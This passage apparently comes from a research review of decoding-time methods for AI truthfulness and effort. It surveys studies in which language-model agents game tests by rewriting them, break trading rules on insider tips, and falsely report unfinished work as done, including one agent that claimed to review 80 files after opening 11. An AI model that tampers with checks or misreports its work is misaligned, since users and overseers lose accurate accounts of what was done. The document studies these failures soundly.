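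Contrastive decoding had the opposite effect on the same model. With LLaMA-7B as the weaker model, LLaMA-33B's share of truthful answers rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, but it answered "I have no comment" 62.7% of the time and its share of informative answers fell from 69% to 45%. Its accuracy on maths word problems also fell, from 33.8% to 28.4%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the larger model was better at following instructions. The prompt mentioned "I have no comment" as a possible answer, so subtracting the smaller model's predictions would have amplified the larger model's tendency to give it.

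These LLaMA models were trained only to continue text, whereas nearly every model people use today is also trained to follow instructions. When Si and colleagues ran DoLa on four instruction-tuned models, three stayed within half a point of their baseline multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA. The fourth, Llama 3.1 70B, stayed at 41.1% with one choice of layers and fell to 38.2% with the other. Si and colleagues attributed part of the discrepancy with the original results to the prompt, since the original tests included worked examples and theirs did not.

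DoLa also shortened Llama 2 7B's answers to open-ended requests by about 27%, while the average quality rating fell only from 6.96 to 6.79. The shorter answers may be harmless, but anyone who adopts DoLa to get more complete work should check for them.

ROSE raised TruthfulQA accuracy on all four models, by 3 to 14 points. But on the 70B model, accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 48.8%, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 88% to 70%. ROSE also more than doubled the running time on Llama 2 7B.

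### Adding logits from examples or from a trained adapter

Retrieval-augmented decoding, or RAD, pulls the model towards good text instead of pushing it away from bad text. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, start from as few as 10 questions with verified answers. They slide a window of eight tokens along each answer. For every position they store an embedding of the window (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) and the logits that the model itself gives for the next token. During decoding, RAD embeds the latest eight tokens of the new answer and finds every stored window i whose similarity sᵢ exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7. It then adds the stored logits lᵢ, weighted by similarity:

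z̃ = z + α · Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ, where wᵢ = sᵢ / Σⱼ sⱼ

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If no stored window is similar enough, the model decodes as usual. In one example, the greedy answer begins "The Yeti", and the retrieved logits change this to the correct "The coelacanth".

The gains are small. On the last 417 TruthfulQA questions, the combined score rose from 41.1% to 43.3% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 52.3% to 54.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. On two other sets of questions, these models gained 1.0 to 1.4 points. The 7B model's share of truthful answers rose by 1.7 points, or about seven questions. In the same comparison, DoLa did not change the smaller model's TruthfulQA score and raised the larger model's by 1 point.

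Filling RAD's store with honest progress reports is possible in principle but unpromising, because RAD's window is only eight tokens long. A phrase such as "all of the tests now pass, and the" reads the same in a true report and a false one, and the log needed to tell them apart is thousands of tokens earlier.

A logit adapter is a small trained network that reads the model's internal state and outputs a correction for each token, while the model's own weights stay fixed. In TRACE-LD, the adapter that Sun tested most thoroughly in the study below, the result has roughly this form:

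z̃ᵢ = zᵢ + g · δᵢ, with 0 < g < 1 and −2 ≤ δᵢ ≤ 2

The adapter computes the corrections δᵢ and a gate g, which should open when the model is at risk of an error. A correction of 2 multiplies a token's odds against an uncorrected rival by e², or about 7.4, so the adapter can overturn close decisions but not confident ones. TRACE-LD has 2.3 million parameters and trained in about ten minutes on 512 examples.

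### A controlled comparison on instruction-tuned models

*A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) measures how much of the early gains remains on models that already do fairly well. Those gains ranged from 12 points for DoLa to 33 for inference-time intervention, which edits the model's internal activations instead of its logits. The study compares 15 methods on three sets of questions, using five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, four of them instruction-tuned. The methods are temperature and top-p, three earlier methods (DoLa, contrastive decoding and inference-time intervention), three kinds of trained add-on, and seven ways of prompting the model to deliberate.

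Most of the detailed results come from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The score is the percentage of answers that the judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, marked as both truthful and informative. Each method's score appears beside the score for greedy decoding on the same questions.

| Method | Questions | Greedy | With method | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 | −1.5 to +3.5 |
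| TRACE-LD adapter | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 | −4.9 to +1.1 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |
| Fact-checker prompt | 817 | 61.1 | 80.2 | +19.1 | +15.7 to +22.5 |
| DoLa, best of 7 settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 | |
| HiddenSteer add-on | 200 | 56.5 | 52.5 | −4.0 | |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 | |
| Top-p 0.5 | 100 | 59.0 | 61.0 | +2.0 | |
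| Contrastive decoding, λ = 0.5 | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 | |
| LoRA add-on | 100 | 59.0 | 49.0 | −10.0 | |

No method that works on individual tokens clearly beat greedy decoding. A temperature of 0.3, which needs no training or extra computation, did at least as well as any of them, but its gain is too small to distinguish from zero. The intervals are several points wide, so temperature could still have a real benefit of 2 or 3 points, but not 12.

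DoLa's result is weaker evidence because Sun had to reimplement the method (the original code doesn't support Llama 3) and ran it on only 200 questions. All seven choices of layers scored 1 to 3 points below greedy decoding. That is a difference of two to six questions, too few to show that DoLa makes answers worse, but the result is hard to reconcile with the early gains.

Contrastive decoding made the model's answers more cautious. At λ = 0.5, 93% of answers were truthful, against 66% for greedy decoding, but the informative share fell from 69% to 61% and the combined score fell slightly. Sun also varied λ from 0.1 to 2.0, mostly with 50 questions per setting. As λ rose, the informative share dropped from 76% to 42% and the combined score from 66% to 40%, while the truthful share stayed between 84% and 93% without a trend. A stronger contrast therefore made answers less informative without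 making them more truthful, which makes things worse for a user who already thinks the model does too little.

Sun also found that TRACE-LD changed the chosen token at 15.3% of positions, spread evenly throughout the answers. About half of the changes were to function words such as "the" and "of". The gate, which was supposed to open only in risky places, had an average value of 0.997. The adapter was making small adjustments everywhere instead of correcting facts. On HaluEval, a test of knowledge-based hallucination, TRACE-LD lowered the score by 5.8 points, with an interval of 2.4 to 9.2.

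An earlier version of the adapter had seemed to work, gaining 7.5 points on TruthfulQA, but its training data included 27% of the test questions. Sun does not attribute the whole difference between the two versions to this overlap, because they also generated their answers under different conditions.

The large gains in the table come from prompts that make the model reason before it answers. The fact-checker prompt's 19-point gain is inflated because the prompt tells the model to examine common beliefs, and TruthfulQA tests for common false beliefs. An ordinary chain-of-thought prompt (one that asks for step-by-step reasoning) still gained 12 points. Longer answers don't explain this gain, since a version with a tight length limit gained 14 points with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding.

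### How the choice of judge reversed a result

In self-critique, the model writes an answer, criticises it and then revises it. Sun kept all 817 pairs of first and revised answers and later had two other models score the unchanged text.

| Judge | First answer | Revised answer | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9 | 53.6 | +2.7 | +0.1 to +5.3 |
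| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | 35.5 | −3.9 | −6.5 to −1.5 |

Whether self-critique appears to help depends on the judge. It had a statistically significant positive effect on scores from the Llama judge and a statistically significant negative effect on scores from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The judges' scores differed mainly on the 408 revisions that were longer than the first answer, where self-critique raised the Llama judge's scores by 7.1 points and lowered Astra's by 7.4. On the 382 shorter revisions, there was no detectable difference with any judge.

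The revisions were longer partly because the script happened to allow them 256 tokens, compared with 128 for the first answers. As a result, 595 of the 817 first answers stopped mid-sentence, compared with 99 of the revisions. Sun suggests that a strict judge fails an answer for any false claim, so a longer answer has more chances to fail. This is plausible, but without human ratings nobody can say which judge is right, so adding a judge shows only that the result is fragile.

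The adapter's lack of benefit was a more consistent result. Across the two new judges and two runs of the Llama judge, its effect ranged from −2.3 to +1.0 points, and every interval included zero. The wording of a judge's prompt can also affect scores. With three versions of its prompt, the Llama judge scored the same 100 greedy answers at 76%, 80% and 83%.

Sun condenses these lessons into seven requirements for studies of truthfulness:

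1. Report any overlap between training and test questions, with the dataset versions and the examples concerned.
2. Use judges from more than one model family, and report the effect on each label and how often the judges agree.
3. Try at least two wordings of the judge's prompt on the same stored answers.
4. Compare the method with a range of temperature and top-p settings, using the same questions and the same token limits for each pass.
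5. Report answer length, refusals and remarks such as "Here is the revised answer" separately, with the exact filters and the size of each subset.
6. Give intervals for the paired difference from at least 1,000 bootstrap resamples (random redraws of the questions), along with the random seeds and the tests used.
7. Repeat the evaluation, with at least three seeds where that applies, and say what varied and how the study handled failures.

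Parts of Sun's own study fall short of this list. Many comparisons use only 100 or 200 questions, some sample sizes were not recorded, and the chain-of-thought answers are lost, so a second judge cannot score them. The 817-question comparisons deserve the most weight.

A test of cheating can avoid the problems with judges by checking results with a program, as ImpossibleBench does with its contradictory unit tests. Giving each decoder the same token limit matters even more in such a test, because an agent that runs out of tokens will leave parts of the task undone whichever decoder it uses.

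### What a truthfulness score says about honesty

TruthfulQA measures truthfulness, not honesty. A sincere answer fails if it repeats a misconception, but "I have no comment" counts as truthful even from a model that could answer correctly. So even a large, carefully measured gain on TruthfulQA would not show that a decoder makes a model more honest, and the disappointing results don't show that decoding can't improve honesty.

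DoLa shows why better factual accuracy can't be taken as evidence that a model reports its own work honestly. The method favours tokens that become more probable between earlier and later layers, on the assumption that later layers add facts. Suppose an agent's internal state encodes that a script failed, but training has made "done" the likely report. The later layers might then favour the false report, and DoLa would strengthen it. This is speculation, but it is as plausible as the opposite, and none of the studies above tests it.

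Wu and colleagues used their contact puzzles to test whether temperature affects deception. They varied the temperature of OpenAI models from 0 to 1 on puzzles with 10 people, and both the behaviour score and the intention score stayed nearly constant. Several OpenAI models scored well above zero on puzzles of this size, so there was room for improvement. However, the test is narrow because the models had to answer in a single word, which leaves very little for temperature to change.

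Greedy decoding doesn't prevent deception about software work. Liu and colleagues found high rates of deception in tests that used temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it.

### Temperature and cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures the hack rate itself at two temperatures. It gives a model some numbers and a target, and asks for an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and reaches the target. The expression goes in one file and the test is in another, and the model can edit both. The model cheats if the test passes but the expression doesn't solve the original problem.

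Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96.3% of attempts at temperature 0 and 85.0% at temperature 1, almost always by making the test return "true" regardless. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct cheated on 60.7% and 60.0% at the same temperatures, most often by changing the target to a number it could reach. Both models had learned to cheat during the researchers' training, so these rates don't show how often ordinary models cheat. The 7B model's lower rate at temperature 1 may not reflect more honest work, because failed attempts to cheat weren't counted as cheating.

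*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) found that two models broke rules more often when the temperature was raised above 0. It reuses a published scenario in which a model acts as a stock trader and can break the rules by using an insider tip, with 300 runs at each temperature. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6, and the rate declined at higher temperatures. Qwen3 235B's rate rose from 1.7% at temperature 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above. A Mistral model consistently broke the rules at every temperature. Repeated batches of 300 runs at the same temperature differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, far less than the increases for DeepSeek and Qwen.

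A simple model accounts for most of this pattern. Suppose an agent reaches a single fork where it cheats with probability p at temperature 1. At temperature T, the probability becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Lowering the temperature makes a model's likelier choice even more likely. At T = 0.5, a 30% chance of cheating falls to 16%, and a 70% chance rises to 84%, so a lower temperature reduces cheating only when the model is already more likely to be honest. Temperature changes little when the model is nearly certain to cheat or nearly certain not to. That could be why the 3B model's cheating rate didn't change. It may cheat almost always on about 60% of problems and almost never on the rest.

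Real agents make many token choices, and lowering the temperature of each one is not the same as favouring the most likely complete answers. A model with a single choice also can't explain why DeepSeek's rate fell again at temperatures above 0.6. Still, the simple model suggests that running each task several times is an easy check before changing the temperature. A lower temperature is worth trying if the agent cheats on a task in a minority of runs, but changing the temperature is unlikely to help if it cheats in every run or in none.

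If the agent cheats in most runs, the same logic favours a higher temperature, but that can stop the agent from working at all. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) reports how many real software issues Qwen3.5 agents resolved under different sampling rules. At temperature 1, the choice of rule made no significant difference. At temperature 2, the 9B model resolved none of 100 issues under top-p, top-k or unrestricted sampling, because its commands turned into garbled text within a few turns. A low hack rate under those conditions would not be evidence that the agent had become more honest.

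Other cut-offs still worked at high temperatures. The 27B model resolved 72% of issues at temperature 2 with top-nσ, which keeps only the tokens whose logits lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest logit. Dividing every logit by the temperature scales the gaps between logits and their standard deviation equally, so this rule keeps the same tokens at any temperature. That makes this kind of cut-off the better choice for testing how high temperatures affect cheating.

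None of these experiments measures shirking. No published study seems to vary the temperature and count how many requested parts an agent completes, or how often it falsely reports finished work. DoLa, contrastive decoding, RAD and logit adapters have not been tested this way either. By the usual sample-size formula, the temperature test would need only about 100 independent runs at each setting to detect an effect as large as the one in the 7B model. It could be run on any model that still accepts a temperature setting.

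## Making a model work longer before it stops

Some decoding rules are meant to make a model do more work by controlling when it drops an idea or stops. Most apply to reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model ends its reasoning with a special end-of-thinking token, which a decoder can block or make less likely. These rules address shirking more directly than the truthfulness methods do, but nearly all published tests of them measure accuracy on maths and science questions, not how much of a long task the model completes.

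### Penalising a change of approach

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied how often reasoning models abandon one approach to a problem for another. On hard problems, the wrong answers of models such as QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 contained 225% more tokens than the right ones and changed approach far more often. One wrong answer tried 25 approaches in 7,681 tokens and ended in a guess, although the first approach, which took up the first 411 tokens, could have led to the solution. Wang and colleagues call this underthinking.

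A model might also keep changing approach because none of its ideas is any good. To check this, Wang and colleagues had two other models judge whether each abandoned approach could have led to the right answer. The judges approved at least one abandoned approach in over 70% of wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the judges also approved about 18% of bad approaches in a trial. If those errors were independent, an answer with ten bad approaches would have an 87% chance of at least one false approval.

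The remedy is a thought-switching penalty, which works as follows:

1. List the tokens that typically open a new approach, such as "alternatively".
2. Record the position Ψ at which the current approach began.
3. For the next β tokens, subtract α from the logit of every token on the list.
4. After that, leave the logits alone until a new approach begins.

For a candidate token v at position t, the adjusted logit is

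ẑᵥ = zᵥ − α if v is on the list and t < Ψ + β, and zᵥ otherwise

Wang and colleagues chose α = 3 and β = 600 because this combination gave the best accuracy on 60 older problems, where the combinations in their table ranged from 35.2% to 39.8%. Subtracting 3 from a token's logit divides its odds by e³, or about 20. A 60% probability of "alternatively" would fall to 7%, but a 99% probability would fall only to 83%, so the penalty mostly prevents switches that were not already almost certain.

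| Model and test | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with penalty | Switching tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

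GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Each model attempted each problem 32 times, so QwQ gained about 56 right answers in 960 attempts and DeepSeek-R1 gained about 10. Random variation between attempts gives these differences a standard error of up to 2 points. The gain for DeepSeek-R1 could therefore easily be chance. The gain for QwQ is probably real on these problems, but 30 problems are too few to say much about others.

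The explanation is also less certain than the improvement itself. If less switching caused the improvement, the gains should be largest where switching fell most. But QwQ gained most on AIME, where its switching tokens fell by only 14%, and little on the other two tests, where they fell by more than half.

Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway. The model's accuracy was 72.4%, slightly below normal, and it still used 12.0 switching tokens per answer. The penalty controls the wording better than this prompt did. However, the prompt also asked for brevity, which works against persistence, so this comparison is weak evidence of what a well-written instruction could achieve.

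### Blocking the end of reasoning

Budget forcing controls how long a model reasons by removing or inserting the end-of-thinking token. To extend the reasoning, the decoder replaces that token with the word "Wait" when the model picks it, and the model continues. The decoder can also insert the token once the reasoning reaches a limit, which makes the model answer using the reasoning it has done so far.

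*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with a letter-counting example. The model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After the forced "Wait", it reread the question, spelled out the word again and counted three. This is the result a user hopes for when a model has been careless, because the model could do the task and only needed to check its work.

With budget forcing, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%. Muennighoff and colleagues used greedy decoding with one answer per problem, so the model solved 17 problems instead of 15. It also got two more problems right out of 500 on another maths test and six more out of 198 on GPQA Diamond. The researchers had already fine-tuned the model on 1,000 worked examples, so the results do not show how forcing affects an unmodified model. The AIME gain levelled off at six forced continuations,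 and forcing the model to continue too many times could send it into repetitive loops.

Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, ran a much more precise test, with 64 attempts at each AIME problem. They forced three small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs to continue up to three times. They also trained a new token to replace "Wait", keeping the rest of the model frozen. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and all standard errors are below 1 point. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems.

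| Model | Test | No forcing | "Wait" | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | AIME 2024 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Qwen 7B | AIME 2024 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 46.8 |
| Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 88.8 | 91.7 | 94.9 |
| Llama 8B | AIME 2024 | 35.7 | 38.4 | 41.3 |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 78.4 | 84.9 | 93.8 |

Forcing the model to continue helped more on easy problems than on hard ones. That makes sense if it mainly catches careless mistakes, because checking the work again can't supply a missing idea. The wording also mattered. When Ringel and colleagues replaced "Wait" with an explicit instruction to critique the previous step and try again, accuracy on GSM8K stayed about the same or fell.

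Forced continuation can also make a model less likely to put its final answer in a box, as instructed. For the 1.5B model on GSM8K, "Wait" lowered the share of boxed answers from 83% to 77%. Accuracy fell from 66.0% to 62.9% when graded by a program that read only the expected format, but rose, as in the table, when another model graded the answers the program couldn't read. Anyone whose software has to parse the output would see the decline.

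*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used the same three models but kept inserting "Wait" for much longer. With the 1.5B model on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. It then fell to 70.3% as the reasoning grew to about 16,000 tokens, roughly 40 times the original length. Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three maths tests.

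In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, and cut off every attempt at 4,000 tokens. Attempts that hit the limit without an answer received no reward. When the limit was later raised to 64,000 tokens, the trained model still averaged only about 5,000 on AIME problems, compared with 27,000 for the original model. The trained model's accuracy on these problems was 30 points lower.

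Zavidnyi and colleagues then tried to undo this with budget forcing. They removed the trained model's final answer, added "Wait" and repeated this up to four times. The model wrote about 2,700 more tokens, but its accuracy on AIME did not change. Its accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on a coding test. They conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself and had not merely taught the model to stop early. They may be right, but the model's reasoning was still far shorter than the original model's, so the test doesn't rule out gains from much longer continuations.

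### How extra tokens overwrite a right answer

The decoder inserts "Wait" after right and wrong answers alike, so the word doesn't indicate whether the answer is wrong. But the model continues the text it has, and in ordinary writing "wait" usually comes before a correction. A model that had the right answer may therefore look for a mistake that isn't there and change its answer to a wrong one.

A little arithmetic shows when this is worth the risk. Suppose a share a of answers is right, and one forced continuation corrects a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability w. The new share is

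a + (1 − a) × r − a × w

With r = 20% and w = 5%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy rises to 57.5%, but one that starts at 90% falls to 87.5%. Repeating the process makes the losses worse, because the model soon corrects the mistakes it can correct, while every right answer can still become wrong in each round. That would produce the rise and fall that Ghosal and colleagues saw.

Ghosal and colleagues offer a different model. They treat answers as points on a line, with the model's answers spread around one value and the reward highest at another. If d is the distance between the two values and S is the sum of the variances of the answers and the reward curve, the expected reward is

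(1 / √(2πS)) × exp(−d² / 2S)

This is highest when S equals d². If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, more spread gives it a better chance of reaching the right answer by luck, but if its typical answer is already right, d is zero and more spread hurts. They checked this by sampling several answers after each "Wait" and measuring their entropy, or how much they varied. Entropy rose slightly at first, while accuracy improved, and then steeply as accuracy fell.

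They conclude that the early gains are an illusion, which seems too strong. The growing spread is equally consistent with a model that corrects some answers and spoils others, and a user who gets the right count for "raspberry" has a better answer under either explanation. Their practical point is better supported. Accuracy was higher when they used the same number of tokens for several separate attempts and took the most common answer.

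In agentic work, the equivalent of spoiling an answer is changing code that already worked. An agent that has to keep going after finishing may do this because it has little to do except edit what it has made, but none of these experiments measures it.

### Refusing to let the model stop

A minimum-length setting blocks the end marker until the output reaches a set number of tokens. It sets the marker's logit to minus infinity, which redistributes the marker's probability among the other tokens. If the marker had a probability of 98%, every other token becomes 50 times as likely, so a token at 1% rises to 50%.

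A minimum length can help when the most likely continuation is the missing work, as in a numbered list that stops at item five of eight. If the model has nothing to add, the decoder must still produce tokens, and the most likely results are a restatement of what the model has already written, an offer of further help, or invented detail. Because a minimum length only counts tokens, any of these satisfies it as well as real work would.

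Agent tools can use a better condition for when to keep a model working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach a "stop hook", a script that runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. *The Stop Hook That Won’t Let Claude Lie to You*, by codingwithroby, gives an example that runs the project's tests. If any fail, the hook blocks the stop and sends the agent an instruction to read the failures and fix them. The hook serves the same purpose as budget forcing, but it isn't a decoding rule because it adds text to the model's input without changing how tokens are chosen. Its advantage over "Wait" is that it interrupts only when there is evidence of a problem and gives the agent something specific to act on.

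If the agent can't fix the problem, the hook can trap it in a loop. The script therefore lets the agent stop if a hook has already sent it back once. The agent can then stop after one more try even if the tests still fail, so the hook doesn't guarantee finished work. The check itself can also be wrong. Mensch's *Cap your AI assistant's retry storms before the gate becomes the problem* describes "retry storms", in which the agent repeatedly tries to satisfy a faulty hook.

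An agent under this kind of pressure may also cheat, for example by editing the test. GPT-5 cheated much less on ImpossibleBench when it could stop and flag the problem, so a hook should accept a clear report of failure as well as a pass.

What a hook checks matters more than how strictly it enforces the check. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to review and fix. It said all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. A minimum length would not have helped, because the report was already long. A hook that asked for confirmation would not have helped either, since Greenblatt's agents sometimes output the required certificate without doing the work. A hook that counted the opened files in the log would have caught the problem. An agent could still open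 every file without reading any carefully, so a stricter check might require a specific finding for each file and test a sample.

### What an effort setting changes

An effort setting looks like a decoding control, because the user picks a level when sending a request and the weights stay the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes the levels as points along a tradeoff, where more thinking means longer waits and higher usage. Claude Code sends the chosen level to the model's interface with each request.

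However, a level such as "medium" affects how a model reasons only if the model has learned to respond to it. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that stating a token budget in the prompt did not reliably lengthen or shorten reasoning, because models not trained on such cues largely ignored them. Ringel and colleagues describe an earlier method, L1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to keep to the reasoning length a user requests.

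Budget forcing keeps a model going when it would otherwise stop, whereas a trained effort level influences when the model stops and can also affect what it does with the extra tokens, such as reading another file or running a test. But users can only choose from the effort levels that the developer trained the model to follow. The same label may also mean different things in different models, so two models set to "high" are not necessarily working at equal effort.

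### The Claude Code complaints of early 2026

The best-documented public complaint about shirking concerns Claude Code. In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, published on GitHub an audit of 6,852 sessions and called the tool unusable for complex engineering. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports her finding that between late February and early March, Claude Code went from reading several files before making a change to editing almost straight away. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that its average number of code reads before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2.

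Laurenzo also used a stop hook to catch phrases that suggested the agent was avoiding work. It caught 173 in 17 days, and none before 8 March. Knowledge Space's *Agent Scope Evasion* lists, among others, 73 cases of disowning a problem (such as "not caused by my changes"), 40 of asking permission to continue and 18 of stopping too early. Phrase counts are a rough measure, since an agent that says it didn't cause a bug may be right. The lack of earlier hits is informative only if Laurenzo ran the same script on the earlier sessions. The number of reads before an edit is better evidence because it measures what the agent did.

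Anthropic traced the wider complaints to three changes:

| Dates in 2026 | Change | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Default effort in Claude Code lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| 16 to 20 April | An instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

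Only the lower default effort fits the timing of Laurenzo's findings, and it fits imperfectly. The hook's hits began four days after that change, but the move towards editing first had already begun in late February. The bug came later, so it could have contributed only to the last part of her data. The press had reported her audit by 14 April, and by Anthropic's dates the instruction to be brief came after that, so it can't have contributed, although Nolan's July article partly attributes the laziness in the audit to an attempt to make the model more concise.

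Another possible cause is adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason. Anthropic introduced it with Opus 4.6 in early February. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, initially replied that Laurenzo had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the full reasoning from users without reducing it. He later read five transcripts from a user who had complained on the forum Hacker News, where Cherny posts as bcherny. He wrote that every request in them had used high effort, but the model had not reasoned at all on the turns where it made things up, including a version number and a list of software packages. The turns with deep reasoning were correct.

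Five transcripts from a dissatisfied user show that a high effort setting does not guarantee effort at every step, though the sample is small and unrepresentative. Cherny suggested turning off adaptive thinking to give the model a fixed reasoning budget. In the replies, one user said this made a huge difference, while another still got poor results.

The brevity instruction did some harm of its own. Anthropic had tested it for weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not explain how a limit on visible text made the coding worse. It may be because the text between tool calls also serves as working notes, which the model rereads on later steps. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon who spoke to Nolan for the July article, describes a more general pressure towards brevity. He says human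 graders used to favour long answers, developers then pushed for shorter ones to save money, and models pushed too far start to do less than the user asked.

Anthropic also missed the effect of the lower default at first. In its own tests, medium effort showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which looked like a good trade. A small average loss can hide a large loss on the long, difficult tasks where users notice shirking, so a test of effort settings needs to report results on those tasks separately.

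### Whether more effort means more cheating

An agent that works longer may finish the task honestly, or it may have more time to find a way to pass the test without doing the task. No published study seems to have measured one model's hack rate at several effort levels with everything else held fixed. The available evidence comes from comparisons in which other things vary.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) varies the number of linked steps in a task. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two steps, rose sharply at five and then levelled off. The increase was much steeper for models such as OpenAI's o3, whose later training consisted mainly of reinforcement learning for reasoning. But step five is also the first step that the benchmark checks against criteria hidden from the agent, such as held-out data. The jump may therefore be due more to the kind of step than to the length of the chain.

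In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played the word game Wordle on a computer that also held a file containing the solution. The researchers placed the file at six levels of difficulty, from an obvious location to an encrypted file deep in a maze of folders, and ran each model 30 times at each level. The agents cheated less often as the file became harder to reach. Two of the five models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the others. A higher effort setting could make such agents search longer and find the file, or make them better at Wordle, so that they have less reason to look. The experiment doesn't show which effect is larger.

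Running the ImpossibleBench tasks at every effort level would answer the question more directly. Users could do this even on the newest closed models, with a token limit high enough not to cut off the high-effort runs. However, hack rates can't measure whether longer deliberation makes a model's recommendations more honest.

### When more tokens mean more work

The simplest way to make a model work longer is to raise a length limit that cuts its work off. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the original Qwen3.5-4B hit the limit on 95% of its AIME answers and got 9% right. With 64,000 tokens, it hit the limit on 7% and got 79% right. This 70-point gain is far larger than any from forced continuation, and it requires no change to the decoder. When a model seems to stop too early, it makes sense to first check whether its runs are hitting a limit.

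When the limit isn't the problem, interrupting the model can show whether its later tokens are useful. Zavidnyi and colleagues stopped the original model's reasoning at 4,000 tokens and forced it to answer. This raised accuracy by 56 points on GPQA Diamond but only 9 points on AIME, compared with letting the limit cut the model off. By then the model could already answer many of the GPQA science questions, but it generated thousands more tokens on them when it wasn't interrupted. It still needed the extra reasoning for most of the AIME problems it eventually solved.

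The same test would work for an agent. An evaluator could save the agent's files at several points during a run and count how many of the requested parts pass their checks at each point. If the count is still rising when the agent stops, a higher effort setting or a hook that lists the missing parts has a good chance of getting more done. If the count levels off while the transcript keeps growing, the extra tokens are not completing more of the task. If the count falls, the agent is damaging work it had already finished and should have stopped sooner.

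## Why control of the next token can miss the whole answer

An agent's first edit often looks the same whether the agent will finish the job or abandon it. In Greenblatt's codebase conversion, the model sensibly began by adding asynchronous versions of the functions, but it failed because of what it left out afterwards. This suggests that the decoding rules covered so far can't govern how the whole answer turns out, because they use only the immediate step.

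Suppose two tasks give a model the same choice between two tokens, with the same probabilities. In one task the more likely token usually leads to finished work, and in the other it usually leads to a false report. A rule that uses only the tokens and their probabilities must treat both tasks the same way, so it will favour the wrong token in at least one of them. This is true of temperature, top-k, top-p and logit bias at any setting.

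A decoder can still enforce some requirements one step at a time. If a user forbids edits to the test files, software can block each attempt, so no finished run will contain such an edit. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) call such requirements "prefix-checkable" and point out that many interesting properties don't qualify. Completeness doesn't, because a report can still mention a failure at any point before it ends. Blocking edits also prevents only one kind of cheating. Some models in ImpossibleBench special-cased the test inputs instead.

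A decoder that picks one token at a time can still take the whole answer into account if it has an estimate of how the answer would turn out after each candidate token.

### Sharpening each step or the whole answer

Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. Writing α for 1/T, c for the text so far and v for a candidate token, low-temperature sampling uses

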